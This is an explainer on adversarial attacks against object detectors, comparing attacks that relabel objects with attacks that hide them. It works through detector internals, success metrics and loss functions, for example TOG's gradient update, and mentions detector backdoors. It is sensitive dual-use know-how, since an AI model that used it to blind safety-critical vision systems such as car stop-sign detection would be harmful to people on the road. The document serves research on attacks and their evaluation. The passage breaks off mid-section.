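# Changing an object's label or hiding it: two attacks on object detectors compared

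## What does it mean to relabel an object rather than hide it?

An object detector is a program that lists the objects in a picture. Each entry has a label, such as "person" or "stop sign", and a rectangle, called the bounding box, that marks where the object is. Self-driving cars use detectors to find traffic signs, and surveillance systems use them to find intruders. Current detectors are neural networks, which run the picture through many layers of arithmetic. Training tunes the weights in these layers, using pictures in which people have already boxed and labelled the objects.

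Small, carefully chosen changes to a picture's pixels can make a neural network's output badly wrong, even though the picture looks the same to a person. An attacker can use such changes against an object detector in three ways. A label-switch attack keeps an object's box in the detector's output but changes its label to one the attacker chose. A hiding attack removes the box and its label, so the detector reports nothing where the object stands. A creation attack adds a box and label for an object that is not there.

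### From picture to list

A detector scores many rectangles, called candidate boxes, at different positions in the picture and in different sizes and shapes, then discards most of them. The detector in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) has 98 candidates per picture, while the one in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) starts from nine at each of about 2,400 positions, or more than 20,000 in total. Several candidates usually overlap the same object.

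Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, write each candidate as a short list of numbers. Four give the position and size of the box. One, the objectness score, is the estimated probability that the box contains any object. The rest are class probabilities, one for each kind of object the detector can recognize. Some detectors have no objectness score and instead add a background class, which means "no object here".

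Two filters turn the candidates into the final list. The detector first multiplies each candidate's objectness score by its highest class probability and drops those whose result falls below the confidence threshold. It then removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the best-scoring box and discards the others that overlap it heavily. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of NMS that works through one class at a time, so a "stop sign" box and an "umbrella" box in the same place can both reach the final list.

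Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector discards boxes scoring below 0.5, and that one box fits a stop sign closely. Its objectness score is 0.9, and its class probabilities are 0.95 for "stop sign" and 0.02 for "umbrella". Its overall score is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, so the detector reports a stop sign. If an attacker lowers "stop sign" to 0.05 and raises "umbrella" to 0.9 without changing objectness, the score is 0.81 and the detector reports the same box as an umbrella. If the attacker instead lowers objectness to 0.1 without changing the class probabilities, the score falls below 0.1 and the detector discards the box, even though "stop sign" is still by far its most likely class.

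Changing one candidate box is rarely enough. NMS discarded the neighbouring boxes only because they overlapped a higher-scoring one, so if the attacker suppresses only the best box, the second best takes its place and the detector still reports a stop sign. To hide the sign, the attacker has to push every candidate that could represent it below the threshold. To relabel it, the attacker has to change at least one candidate to "umbrella" and eliminate any that would still be labelled "stop sign".

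### How different detectors register an object

One-stage detectors go from picture to scored boxes in a single pass. The original YOLO, described in *You Only Look Once*, divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell produces two boxes, each with a confidence score for holding an object and fitting it well, plus one set of class probabilities that both boxes share. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) separates whether an object is present from what it is more sharply. It gives every box its own objectness score and an independent yes-or-no score for each class, so one box can be both "woman" and "person". Because the class scores need not add up to one, they can all be low at once, which gives an attacker a second way to hide an object.

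The one-stage detector in *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) has no objectness score. For each box, it computes class probabilities that add up to one, with class 0 standing for "no object". If probability moves from "stop sign" to "umbrella", the label can switch. If it moves to class 0, the sign can disappear, so hiding an object from SSD amounts to relabelling it as nothing. The sign can also disappear if the probability spreads over so many classes that none passes the threshold. RetinaNet, the one-stage detector in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), also has no separate objectness score, so its class scores must indicate both whether an object is present and what it is. When Redmon and Farhadi tried RetinaNet's focal loss on YOLOv3, mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score for detectors, fell by about two points. They tentatively suggested that YOLOv3's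 separate objectness score had already solved the problem that the loss was meant to solve.

Faster R-CNN has two stages. The first, a region proposal network, gives every candidate region an objectness score and passes on the promising ones, around 300 per image. The second, the detector from *Fast R-CNN* (2015), assigns each proposal to an object class or to background and adjusts its box. An attacker can therefore hide an object by stopping the first stage from proposing it or by making the second stage classify it as background. The attacker can change the object's label only in the second stage, and only if the first still proposes the box. The design is old for the field, but *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still calls it a leading choice where accuracy matters most, including in autonomous driving.

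Transformer detectors do without most of these components. The first, DETR, introduced by Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, has a fixed number of output slots. *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) gives the number as 100 for COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object. Each slot outputs one box and either a class or "no object", which Carion and colleagues compare to the background class of older detectors. Training pairs each real object with exactly one slot and teaches the remaining slots to output "no object", so duplicates are rare and DETR needs no NMS. Its successors also try to prevent duplicates. DINO, according to *A Survey of Visual Transformers* (2021), trains with extra "no object" examples so that several slots near one object do not all report it. The attacker's choice looks much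 the same as with SSD, since the probability can move to another class or to "no object", but there is no large group of near-identical boxes that could replace the best one.

### The two attacks as changes to the list

Detector designs differ, but they all output a list of labeled boxes, so we can define the attacks without referring to the detector's internals. Let D(x) be the list the detector returns for the clean picture x, and D(x′) the list for the attacked picture x′. Take one entry (b, s) in D(x), where b is the box and s is the source label, and let t be the target label, different from s. We say that two boxes mark the same object if their IoU is at least a fixed threshold τ, commonly 0.5.

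- **Label switch:** D(x′) contains an entry (b′, t) with IoU(b, b′) ≥ τ, and no box that overlaps b this much still carries the label s.
- **Hiding:** D(x′) contains no entry, under any label, whose box overlaps b by τ or more.

These conditions follow *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), except for the requirement that the old label be gone. The paper describes the label-switching attack as replacing the source label, but its success formula requires only a box with the target label. Studies differ in how they count successes.

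An object cannot be both relabeled and hidden, because relabeling requires an overlapping box and hiding requires that there be none. It can be neither and still be detected wrongly, for example when the box remains but its label is neither the true one nor the attacker's target. If an attack shrinks a stop sign's box until it barely overlaps the original, the definition counts the sign as hidden, even though the detector's output still includes a "stop sign" near the right place. Nguyen and colleagues also classify an attack that can shrink boxes as hiding.

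Hiding an object has a single goal, but relabeling it can target any wrong class, of which COCO has 79. Some are much closer to the true class than others. Chow and colleagues target either the wrong class to which the detector gave the highest probability or the one with the lowest. In one of their pictures, targeting the most probable wrong class turns a person into a dog and a dog into a cat, while targeting the least probable turns both into aeroplanes.

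An attacker who accepts any wrong label has an easier task, because the attack succeeds if an overlapping box remains and its label is no longer s. Papers call this an untargeted or non-targeted attack, but they often use the same terms for an attack that accepts any error. Chow and colleagues ran an attack of this second kind against Faster R-CNN on four pictures, with no control over which error would result. On three pictures the detector missed the real objects and reported false ones, and on the fourth, which showed two cats, it reported nothing.

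The terminology is inconsistent throughout this literature. Depending on the paper, a label switch is called mislabelling, miscategorisation or misclassification, and hiding is called vanishing, disappearance, suppression or evasion. The term "targeted" is even more confusing. Chow and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both apply it to hiding as well, reasoning that the attacker has a definite result in mind, but many readers will take it to mean that the attacker picked a class.

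### What happens to a stop sign

*TOG* uses a street picture with a stop sign as its recurring example. After the relabeling attack, the detector still draws a box around the sign but labels it "umbrella". A car in the same picture keeps its correct label, because the attack was set up to change only stop signs. After the hiding attack, the detector detects no objects in the picture.

If the only relevant rule in a car's driving software is to brake for stop signs, relabeling a stop sign has the same effect as hiding it, because the detector's list of objects contains no stop sign in either case. The effects can differ if the software also uses other detections, because relabeling adds a false object of a kind the attacker chose. An umbrella by the road may trigger nothing, but a speed-limit sign might well make the car speed up, which hiding a sign could not do by itself.

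Hiding an object leaves no entry for it in the detector's output, which for some purposes is more dangerous than a wrong label. A routine that steers clear of every box, whatever its label, would still avoid a pedestrian whom an attacker had relabelled as a dog, but not one who was missing from the list. Which attack does more harm therefore depends largely on whether the later software relies on the labels or the boxes. Relabelling also leaves a false entry that a checking program can examine for implausible results, such as an umbrella on a pole at a junction.

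### What the attacker can reach

Attackers can carry out either attack with different kinds of access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model, including its weights, and can calculate how to change each pixel. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks that access, so they compute the change on another model and try the result on the target detector. Some attackers can also send the target pictures and see its outputs, which gives them an intermediate level of access. An attacker in the physical world may have no access to the camera's pixels and instead prints an adversarial patch, a visible pattern that covers one region and has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. An attacker who controls part of the training data can plant a backdoor, so that the trained detector behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the picture.

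### From Dense Adversary Generation to TOG

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) built on earlier work on fooling image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, and attacked detectors. They treated a detector as a classifier that runs on many rectangles, or proposals, at once. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), assigns a random wrong label to each proposal of a Faster R-CNN detector, then alters the picture in small steps that lower the score of the right label and raise the score of the wrong one.

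Altering the picture caused a problem that does not arise with classifiers. The region proposal network proposed new boxes, and the detector could still classify some of them correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore loosened the NMS step inside the proposal network while computing the attack, raising its IoU limit from 0.70 to 0.90. This increased the number of proposals from around 300 to around 3,000 per picture, dense enough that errors on the attacked boxes carried over to new ones nearby. On the 4,952 test pictures of PASCAL VOC 2007, another standard collection, the attack reduced the mAP of one Faster R-CNN model from 69.14% to 5.92%, with changes too faint to see.

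Reviewers disagree about whether DAG is a targeted attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls it targeted because it needs a specific wrong label for every proposal, while *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and Chow and colleagues call it non-targeted. The algorithm fits the second reading better, since it draws the labels at random and drops a proposal from the calculation as soon as its label is wrong, whether or not it has reached the assigned label. The draw also includes the background class, so the formula as written can assign "no object" as the wrong label. DAG therefore doesn't clearly separate relabelling from hiding, although an attacker who chose the labels by hand could use the same method to aim for either.

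Chow and colleagues explicitly distinguish relabeling from hiding in their attack TOG (Targeted adversarial Objectness Gradient), which first appeared as a technical report in November 2019. Training adjusts a detector's weights, but TOG keeps them fixed and adjusts the picture until the detector's output approaches a list that the attacker has written in advance. That list is empty for hiding, and for relabeling it is the detector's own list with the labels changed. The experiments used the same limits for both attacks, of ten steps and a change of at most 0.031 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 levels in an ordinary image file. Because TOG does not depend on region proposals, it works on one-stage detectors such as YOLOv3 and SSD, which DAG cannot attack directly. Of the seven attacks compared in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, only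 TOG lets the attacker choose the new label.

Few later methods cover both attacks. Nguyen and colleagues list 23 attacks on detectors, of which 11 hide objects and 6 change labels. Only TOG and a method by Yin and colleagues, which chooses false labels that fit the rest of the scene, do both. Most of the evidence on how the two attacks differ therefore comes from comparing one team's hiding attack with another team's relabeling attack, often tested on different detectors and pictures.

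## How is success counted for each kind of attack?

Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that had the intended effect. The rate depends on what counts as the intended effect and on whether each object or each picture counts as one attempt. Hiding and relabelling have different goals, so they need different tests, and the choice of test can determine which attack looks stronger.

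### Counting object by object

Chow and colleagues run the detector on the clean picture, treat every entry in its output as an object to attack, and look for that object in the output for the attacked picture. As before, D(x) and D(x′) are the output lists for the clean and attacked pictures, (b, s) is a clean box with its source label, t is the target label, and τ is the IoU threshold. N is the number of clean entries over all test pictures.

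- Hiding ASR = (number of entries (b, s) for which no (b′, c) in D(x′) has IoU(b, b′) ≥ τ) ÷ N
- Label-switch ASR = (number of entries (b, s) for which some (b′, c) in D(x′) has IoU(b, b′) ≥ τ and c = t) ÷ N

A hiding attack succeeds only if the detector predicts no box that overlaps the object, while a label switch succeeds only if at least one overlapping box has the target label. If an attacker tries to get a stop sign labeled as an umbrella and the detector misses the sign entirely, the label switch has failed.

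N includes only what the detector reported before the attack, so objects it had already missed don't count as successes for either attack. But N also includes false detections. If the detector mistook a coat stand for a person, making that "person" vanish counts as a success.

Chow and colleagues add a misdetection rate for label-switch attacks, under which any wrong label counts as a success (c ≠ s instead of c = t). This rate cannot be lower than the label-switch ASR, and the difference between them is the share of objects that got a wrong label the attacker didn't choose. In their experiments, this difference was much larger when they targeted the least probable class than when they targeted the most probable one.

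Because neither label test requires the source label to disappear, a sign that the detector reports as both a stop sign and an umbrella counts as a success. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with BadDet, an earlier backdoor attack. Their true detection rate is the share of attacked objects that the detector still reports under the source label. On COCO pictures, BadDet's label-switch ASR was above 99% on all three detectors they tried, but the true detection rate was 45% on Faster R-CNN, 58% on DINO and 76% on FCOS, a one-stage detector. At the FCOS rate, a driving program that searches the detector's list for stop signs would still find most of the attacked signs.

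Dunnett and colleagues use a looser test for hiding than Chow and colleagues do, counting an object as hidden whenever the detector no longer reports its source label, even if it reports a new one. A better name for this count is "source label lost". Its one advantage is that it applies equally to both attacks. For a label switch, it is 100% minus the true detection rate.

### Why mAP cannot rank the two attacks

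Many papers report the fall in mean average precision (mAP), either instead of an attack success rate (ASR) or alongside it. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists nine earlier patch attacks, eight of which were evaluated with mAP.

To compute mean average precision (mAP), one ranks the detector's boxes for each class by confidence. Precision is the share of those boxes that mark a real object of the class, and recall is the share of the real objects that the boxes find. Average precision (AP) summarises precision across all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of AP over the classes. Nguyen and colleagues instead use AP for the average over classes at one IoU threshold and mAP for the average over several thresholds.

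A hidden stop sign is a miss, which lowers recall for "stop sign". A stop sign relabelled as an umbrella is the same miss plus a false alarm for "umbrella", which can also lower precision for that class. Suppose a test set has ten stop signs and ten umbrellas, and the detector finds them all without an attack. Hiding every sign gives an AP of 0 for signs and 1 for umbrellas, so mAP is 0.5. Relabelling every sign as an umbrella also gives an AP of 0 for signs, but the AP for umbrellas depends on the detector's confidence scores. If the ten false umbrellas all score below the real ones, the AP for umbrellas stays at 1 and mAP is again 0.5. If they all score above the real ones, the AP for umbrellas falls to 0.5 (in the interpolated form that Chow and colleagues use) and mAP falls to 0.25. The lower mAP does not mean that relabelling succeeded more often, because both attacks succeeded on every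 sign.

An attack that covers all classes usually leaves little mAP to compare. For example, Chow and colleagues' hiding and label-switch attacks both lowered mAP below 7% on every detector they tested.

mAP also falls for reasons that have nothing to do with either goal. Cao and colleagues show pictures in which a patch broke a person's box into several fragments, or shrank it until it no longer matched the original. The mAP dropped almost to zero, although the detector still boxed some part of every person. Dunnett and colleagues found duplicate boxes, and phantom boxes near the objects, after an earlier backdoor attack that was meant to hide them.

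Counting misses and false alarms separately gives more information. Nguyen and colleagues define the false-negative rate as misses divided by all real objects, and the false-positive rate as false alarms divided by all negative examples. A hiding attack raises the false-negative rate, a creation attack raises the false-positive rate, and a label switch raises both. The false-positive rate is hard to apply to detectors because a picture has no natural number of absent objects to divide by. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which attacks detectors for radar images, instead reports false alarms per image.

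Even together, the two rates do not identify a label switch, because an attack that hides a stop sign and makes the detector report an umbrella in the sky also raises both. To tell the two cases apart, a study has to match each box to an object. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) does part of this by counting a label switch only when the original object disappears from the output and the target class appears. It also checks the size of the new box, because an absurdly small one would probably alert an anomaly detector.

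Counting boxes can also understate the damage when an attack changes labels but leaves the boxes in place. *Fluently Lying* (2026) defines an index equal to the percentage of mAP an attack destroys minus the percentage of detections it removes. A perfect hiding attack would score 0 because it removes all detections and all accuracy, while a perfect label switch on every object could approach 100. The paper reports a value of 63 in one setting, where a monitor that only counted boxes would have missed most of the damage.

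### One hundred objects, two attacks

In this invented example, a detector correctly reports 100 objects in clean pictures, and an attacker tries each attack on all of them. No object ends up with two labels.

| Outcome | Hiding attack | Label-switch attack |
|---|---|---|
| No overlapping box | 90 | 7 |
| Overlapping box, target label | no target | 70 |
| Overlapping box, other wrong label | 6 | 20 |
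| Unchanged | 4 | 3 |

The hiding attack achieves its goal on 90% of objects, and the label-switch attack achieves its goal on 70%. If any wrong label counts as success, the label-switch attack gains another 20 objects and the two tie at 90%. The hiding attack also loses its lead when success is counted as "source label lost". It removed the source label from 96 objects (90 + 6) and the label-switch attack did so from 97 (70 + 20 + 7), a difference that would be too small to mean anything in a real experiment.

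The false-negative rate is 96% for hiding and 97% for relabelling. There are 6 false alarms for hiding and 90 for relabelling.

Each of these counts can be the right one, depending on whether the software that uses the detector's output relies on labels or boxes. Against a program that only looks for the source label, the attacks are almost equal, at 96 and 97. Against one that steers around every box, hiding works 90 times and relabelling 7 times. One paper's 96% for "hiding" can't be compared directly with another's 70% for "misclassification" if the first measures how often the source label was lost and the second measures how often the target label was reached.

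### How the thresholds move the figures

Suppose an attack on a stop sign leaves a single box over it, labelled "umbrella", with a confidence score of 0.6 and an IoU of 0.6 with the original box. If the confidence and IoU thresholds are both 0.5, the attack counts as a successful label switch. If only the confidence threshold is raised to 0.7, the detector drops the box and the sign counts as hidden. If only the IoU threshold is raised to 0.7, the box stays in the output but no longer counts as the same object, so the sign also counts as hidden.

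For a fixed set of objects, raising either threshold never lowers the attack success rate for hiding and never raises it for label switching. A study with strict thresholds therefore favours hiding, regardless of how the attacks are designed.

The confidence threshold can greatly affect the measured success rate. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measured attack success at several thresholds on pictures of one person, and success rose with the threshold on all six detectors. For YOLO26s, it rose from 40.7% at a threshold of 0.1 to 67.9% at 0.7. For GDINO-Tiny, an open-vocabulary detector that looks for whatever a user names in words, it rose from 4.5% at 0.1 to 81.2% at 0.4. GDINO-Tiny therefore looks far more robust than YOLO26s at the lowest threshold, but less robust when the two are compared at the highest threshold tried on each.

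Default confidence thresholds differ between detectors, so they don't provide a common standard for counting success. *Fluently Lying* gives 0.25 as the usual default for YOLO detectors, while Chow and colleagues give 0.70 for Faster R-CNN. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) warns that a high hiding ASR at one high threshold is "often fragile" and may collapse when the threshold drops slightly. It plots ASR over the full range of thresholds, which is better practice for both attacks.

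Cao and colleagues use the strictest overlap rule. Under their practical attack success rate (PASR), a person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches the person's original box. They reason that a car would still brake if the detector found only half of a pedestrian. In crowds, the rule can count a person as not hidden even when the detector has missed them completely, because a neighbour's box might touch theirs.

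### Counting pictures instead of objects

Some studies measure the share of pictures on which an attack succeeded, which Nguyen and colleagues call the fooling ratio. A picture often holds several objects, so researchers must also decide how many of them the attack has to affect to count as a success.

*DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor attack that an everyday object such as a mug can trigger, and it counts success very differently for the two goals. A label switch succeeds on a picture if at least one box with the target label overlaps a real object that didn't already belong to the target class. Hiding succeeds only if the detector misses every object of the chosen class or, in the version aimed at all classes, every object in the picture. The paper's appendix describes the attack success rate (ASR) in one place as a percentage of objects, but its formulas divide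 by the number of pictures.

Suppose the 100 invented objects are spread over 20 pictures, five in each and all of one class, and the attack succeeds or fails on each object independently. With a 70% chance per object, the label-switch attack reaches its target at least once in 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, of pictures. With a 90% chance per object, the hiding attack removes all five in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of pictures. Hiding leads by 20 points when successes are counted by object but trails by about 41 when they are counted by picture. Real successes within one picture are probably not independent, which would narrow the gap, but counting by picture still favours relabelling whenever a picture has more than one object.

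Under PASR, an attack instead succeeds on a picture if it hides even one person, because one undetected pedestrian is enough for a collision. By that rule, the invented hiding attack would succeed on more than 99.99% of pictures.

Cao and colleagues scored the same patches by PASR and by an ordinary per-object ASR, which counts a person as missed when no "person" box overlaps the original by at least 0.5. Their results show that PASR's ban on any overlap lowers the score, while its count by picture raises it. A patch from T-SEA, an earlier attack, trained on YOLOv2 and tested on YOLOv3, scored 52% on the ordinary ASR and 36% on PASR, so the ban had the larger effect. A T-SEA patch trained on Faster R-CNN and tested on YOLOv5 scored 41% on the ordinary ASR and 47% on PASR, so counting by picture had the larger effect.

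### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Nguyen and colleagues explain why published results can rarely be compared fairly. Studies use different detectors, test on full datasets, subsets or private collections, define their own metrics, attack all classes or only one, and allow different numbers of queries to the detector.

A fair test would try both attacks on the same detector and the same objects, all of which the detector labels correctly in the clean pictures. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes*, for instance, uses about 120 pedestrians that the detector recognised with the highest confidence. That is a reasonable choice, but a hiding rate on those pedestrians is not comparable with a relabelling rate on ordinary ones.

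A fair comparison gives both attacks the same access to the detector and the same limits on pixel changes and number of steps or, for patches, the same size and position. A patch also covers part of the object, so a plain grey patch in the same place is a useful control for how many detections are lost to covering alone. The target label needs a rule fixed in advance, such as the most probable wrong class, because choosing the easiest target after seeing the results makes the attacker's task simpler.

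The confidence threshold, IoU threshold and NMS settings must also be the same for both attacks. The study should report results over a range of thresholds, because strict ones favour hiding. Dunnett and colleagues place the trigger on one object at a time and make a separate test picture for each. This prevents a change to one object from altering the result for its neighbour, and it removes the need to choose between "any object" and "every object".

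Finally, the study should report how many objects end up with no box, the target label, another wrong label or no change, and separately count those that carry both the old label and a new one. Readers can use these counts to calculate every per-object rate described above.

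## Why do the two attacks need different loss functions?

To carry out either attack, the attacker must express the desired outcome as a loss, a single number that a computer can lower step by step. In training, the loss measures how far the detector's output is from the boxes and labels that people provided. An attack replaces these with a false list that the attacker wrote. Hiding and relabelling need different false lists, so their losses act on different parts of the output.

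### Training in reverse

TOG, the attack by Chow and colleagues, holds the detector's weights W fixed and changes the picture. It starts from the clean picture x and repeats this update:

next x′ = clip[ x′ − α × sign( ∂L(x′, O*, W) / ∂x′ ) ]

Here O* is the false list and L is the loss. The derivative, or gradient, has one entry for each pixel value, and each entry measures how fast the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value moves by the same small step α in whichever direction lowers the loss. The clip then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the clean picture.

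TOG uses α = 0.008 and ε = 0.031, so a pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit on the fourth of the ten steps. TOG also runs the detector on the altered picture at every step and stops early if the attack has succeeded.

The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying the whole loss by a positive constant changes nothing, but the balance between its parts matters. If raising a pixel's value would lower one part and increase another, the value moves in the direction that improves the part with the larger slope. Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, therefore expected attacks to get harder as the number of parts grows, because a change to one pixel is less likely to improve all of them.

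An attacker can also flip the minus sign and move the output away from a correct list instead of towards a false one. This causes errors but doesn't determine which kind. *TOG*'s creation attack uses this method to move the output away from the detector's own list. The untargeted attack in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, the later paper by the same team, uses nearly the same formula but replaces the detector's own list with the true one. The resulting errors varied from picture to picture. To choose between hiding and relabelling an object, the attacker has to specify the false list that the output should move towards.

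### The loss for each attack

Chow and colleagues use YOLOv3 to explain their losses. During training, YOLOv3 assigns each object on the correct list to one candidate box. If C is a candidate's objectness score and p is one of its class probabilities, the training loss adds up four parts:

- **Object:** −log C for each candidate with an assigned object.
- **No object:** −log(1 − C) for every other candidate.
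- **Box:** the squared errors in position and size, for each candidate with an assigned object.
- **Class:** −log p for the listed class and −log(1 − p) for every other class, again only for candidates with an assigned object.

Fixed weights multiply the no-object and box parts.

For hiding, the false list is empty, so no candidate has an assigned object. Three of the four parts disappear, leaving

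hiding loss = λ × Σ −log(1 − C), summed over all candidates,

where λ is the fixed weight. The loss falls as objectness scores fall, and class probabilities play no part in it.

The two papers by Chow and colleagues define this loss differently, but the definitions are equivalent for YOLOv3. *TOG* uses the full training loss with an empty list, while *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* uses the objectness loss alone. An empty list leaves only the objectness part of the training loss, and the sign function cancels λ. Redmon and Farhadi likewise state that a box with no assigned object incurs only the objectness loss.

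For a label switch, the false list is the detector's own list with the label changed. The loss keeps all four parts, but only the class part requires the detector's output to change. The box part starts at zero because the false list uses the detector's own boxes, and the object part starts low because the detector already gives a high confidence that an object is there. Minimizing the loss preserves the box and its objectness because these two parts grow if the attack disturbs them.

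The strength of each push depends on the logit behind each score. A logit z is the unbounded number that the network calculates before the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts it into a score between 0 and 1. A score p has the logit ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so a score of 0.5 has a logit of 0. For the logarithmic losses above, the slope of the loss with respect to a logit is the current score minus the target score.

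The stop sign from the first section has an objectness score of 0.90 and class probabilities of 0.95 for "stop sign" and 0.02 for "umbrella". If we ignore λ, the hiding loss has a slope of 0.90 − 0 = 0.90 for objectness and zero for the class scores. The relabelling loss has a slope of 0.02 − 1 = −0.98 for "umbrella", 0.95 for "stop sign" and only 0.90 − 1 = −0.10 for objectness, so the relabelling attack at first acts almost entirely on the two class scores. If objectness falls to 0.5 during the attack, its slope becomes −0.5, and the loss pushes it back up five times as hard as at the start.

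Li and Shafto also use TOG's update, but for relabelling they lower the class loss alone. Nothing in that version stops objectness from falling.

### How many candidates each loss acts on

YOLOv3 predicts three boxes at each position on three grids. For a picture of 416 by 416 pixels, the size Chow and colleagues used, the grids measure 13 by 13, 26 by 26 and 52 by 52, which gives 10,647 candidate boxes. The hiding loss pushes down the objectness of all of them. The slope for each candidate equals its objectness, so a candidate at 0.9 is pushed down ninety times as hard as one at 0.01. If the attack suppresses the best box over a stop sign but a neighbouring box remains at 0.8, the loss is still high, and the attack goes on to lower the neighbour's objectness.

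The label-switch loss changes only the assigned candidate's label to umbrella. In Chow and colleagues' formula, the other candidates over the sign fall under the no-object part, so the attack tries to suppress them. When training YOLOv3, however, Redmon and Farhadi ignored a candidate's objectness error if its starting shape overlapped a real object by more than 0.5 without being the best match. An attacker who copies their training code would therefore use a loss that leaves out some close neighbours, and these could still be detected as stop signs unless the change to the assigned box affected them too.

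NMS runs after all of this and either keeps or deletes each box, so it has no useful slope, and the losses act on the candidates before it runs. It can still affect whether a label switch works. Suppose one candidate over the sign has an overall score of 0.8 for "umbrella", while a neighbour still has 0.7 for "stop sign". If NMS ignores labels, it deletes the neighbour and the attack succeeds. If it handles one class at a time, both boxes survive. If the scores were reversed, an NMS that ignores labels would delete the umbrella box and the attack would fail. NMS can't help with hiding in this way, because it never deletes the last box over an object.

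The empty list is also practical because it is the same for every picture. Chow and colleagues could therefore train one pattern on 12,800 pictures and use it to hide objects in new ones. The false list for a label switch, however, depends on what each picture contains. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* that a universal relabelling pattern is difficult to make because objects vary in size, colour and position between pictures. They also point out that a label switch is possible only if the detector reports an object in the picture.

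### How the losses change with the detector

A detector without an objectness score needs a different hiding loss. Li and Shafto worked out which parts of the training loss to attack in five detectors. They studied attacks that disguise their target by altering one object in a picture to hide or relabel another. The choice of losses doesn't depend on that disguise.

| Detector | Loss for hiding | Loss for a label switch |
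|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Objectness | Class |
| SSD | Class | Class |
| RetinaNet | Class | Class |
| Faster R-CNN | Objectness in the proposal stage, class in the second stage | Class in the second stage |
| Cascade R-CNN | Objectness in the first stage, class in the three later ones | Class in the three later stages |

SSD is the simplest case because it treats background as one of its classes, so the two attacks use the same loss and differ only in the desired label. Raising the probability of either "background" or "umbrella" lowers that of "stop sign", since the probabilities add up to one.

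Li and Shafto also describe RetinaNet as having an extra class for background. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, which introduced RetinaNet, the detector instead gives each box an independent yes-or-no score for every class, and "no object" means that all these scores are low. Both attacks still use the class loss, but hiding a stop sign from RetinaNet only requires lowering its "stop sign" score, while relabelling it as an umbrella also requires raising its "umbrella" score. Raising "umbrella" does not automatically lower "stop sign" the way it would in SSD.

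For Faster R-CNN, the hiding loss targets both stages. Chow and colleagues also describe an older attack, Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP), that targets only the proposal stage. It lowers the objectness of the proposals and shifts their boxes. RAP's loss contains no class scores, so the attacker cannot use it to choose a new label.

For a label switch on Faster R-CNN, TOG's full loss includes the proposal stage's objectness, which helps keep the proposal. Li and Shafto's class-only loss leaves out the proposal stage. Cascade R-CNN refines its boxes through three successive stages, each with its own class loss, so an attacker who wants a particular label has to lower all three losses with the same pixel changes.

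Li and Shafto did not test transformer detectors, but the losses follow from how DETR's training pairs each listed object with one output slot. If the list is empty, the loss pushes every slot towards "no object". If the stop sign is relabelled as an umbrella, the loss pushes one slot towards "umbrella" at the sign's position and all the others towards "no object", including the slot that reported the stop sign if it is not the one paired with the umbrella. DETR's training loss therefore penalises leftover labels, which YOLOv3's training exception can leave unpenalised.

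### The loss in Dense Adversary Generation

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), the earlier attack on Faster R-CNN by Xie and colleagues, uses a simpler loss:

L = Σ [ score of the correct label − score of the assigned wrong label ], summed over all proposals.

The formula uses raw scores, taken before the detector converts them into probabilities that add up to one. It weights every proposal equally, however confident the detector is. Chow and colleagues restate the formula using the detector's prediction confidence instead of raw scores. This makes it a different function, because a probability close to 1 barely changes when its raw score changes slightly.

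The same formula works for hiding an object if the assigned label is "background". But it has no term for the box or the proposal stage's objectness, so it can't keep either fixed during a label switch.

Two proposals that cover nearly the same pixels are hard to push towards different labels. For each picture, DAG therefore draws one random mapping from correct labels to wrong ones, so that every "dog" proposal, for example, gets the same wrong label. It also includes loosely placed proposals, requiring only that a proposal's overlap with a real object and its score for that object's class both be above 0.1.

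With about 3,000 proposals, most plausible boxes on the altered picture are within a few pixels of one that the attack has already changed. In tests, a denser set made the attack stronger but slower to compute. A hiding attack needs the same coverage, since the detector will find the stop sign again if it classifies even one new proposal as a stop sign.

At each step, TOG changes every pixel value by the same amount, but DAG scales the gradient so that the most influential value changes by half a brightness level on a 0–255 scale and the others change by less. On two Faster R-CNN models, DAG needed an average of 47 and 41 steps, while TOG takes at most ten.

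DAG drops a proposal as soon as its label is wrong. An attacker who wants one particular label would have to change this rule, because DAG could drop a stop sign when the detector labels it "kite", even if the attacker wanted "umbrella". The highest class score may also be too low to pass the confidence threshold, in which case the sign disappears from the output although the attacker only meant to relabel it.

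### One stop sign in logits

In the same stop sign example, the confidence threshold is 0.5, and we assume only one candidate covers the sign. The detector reports a label if objectness times that label's class probability is at least 0.5.

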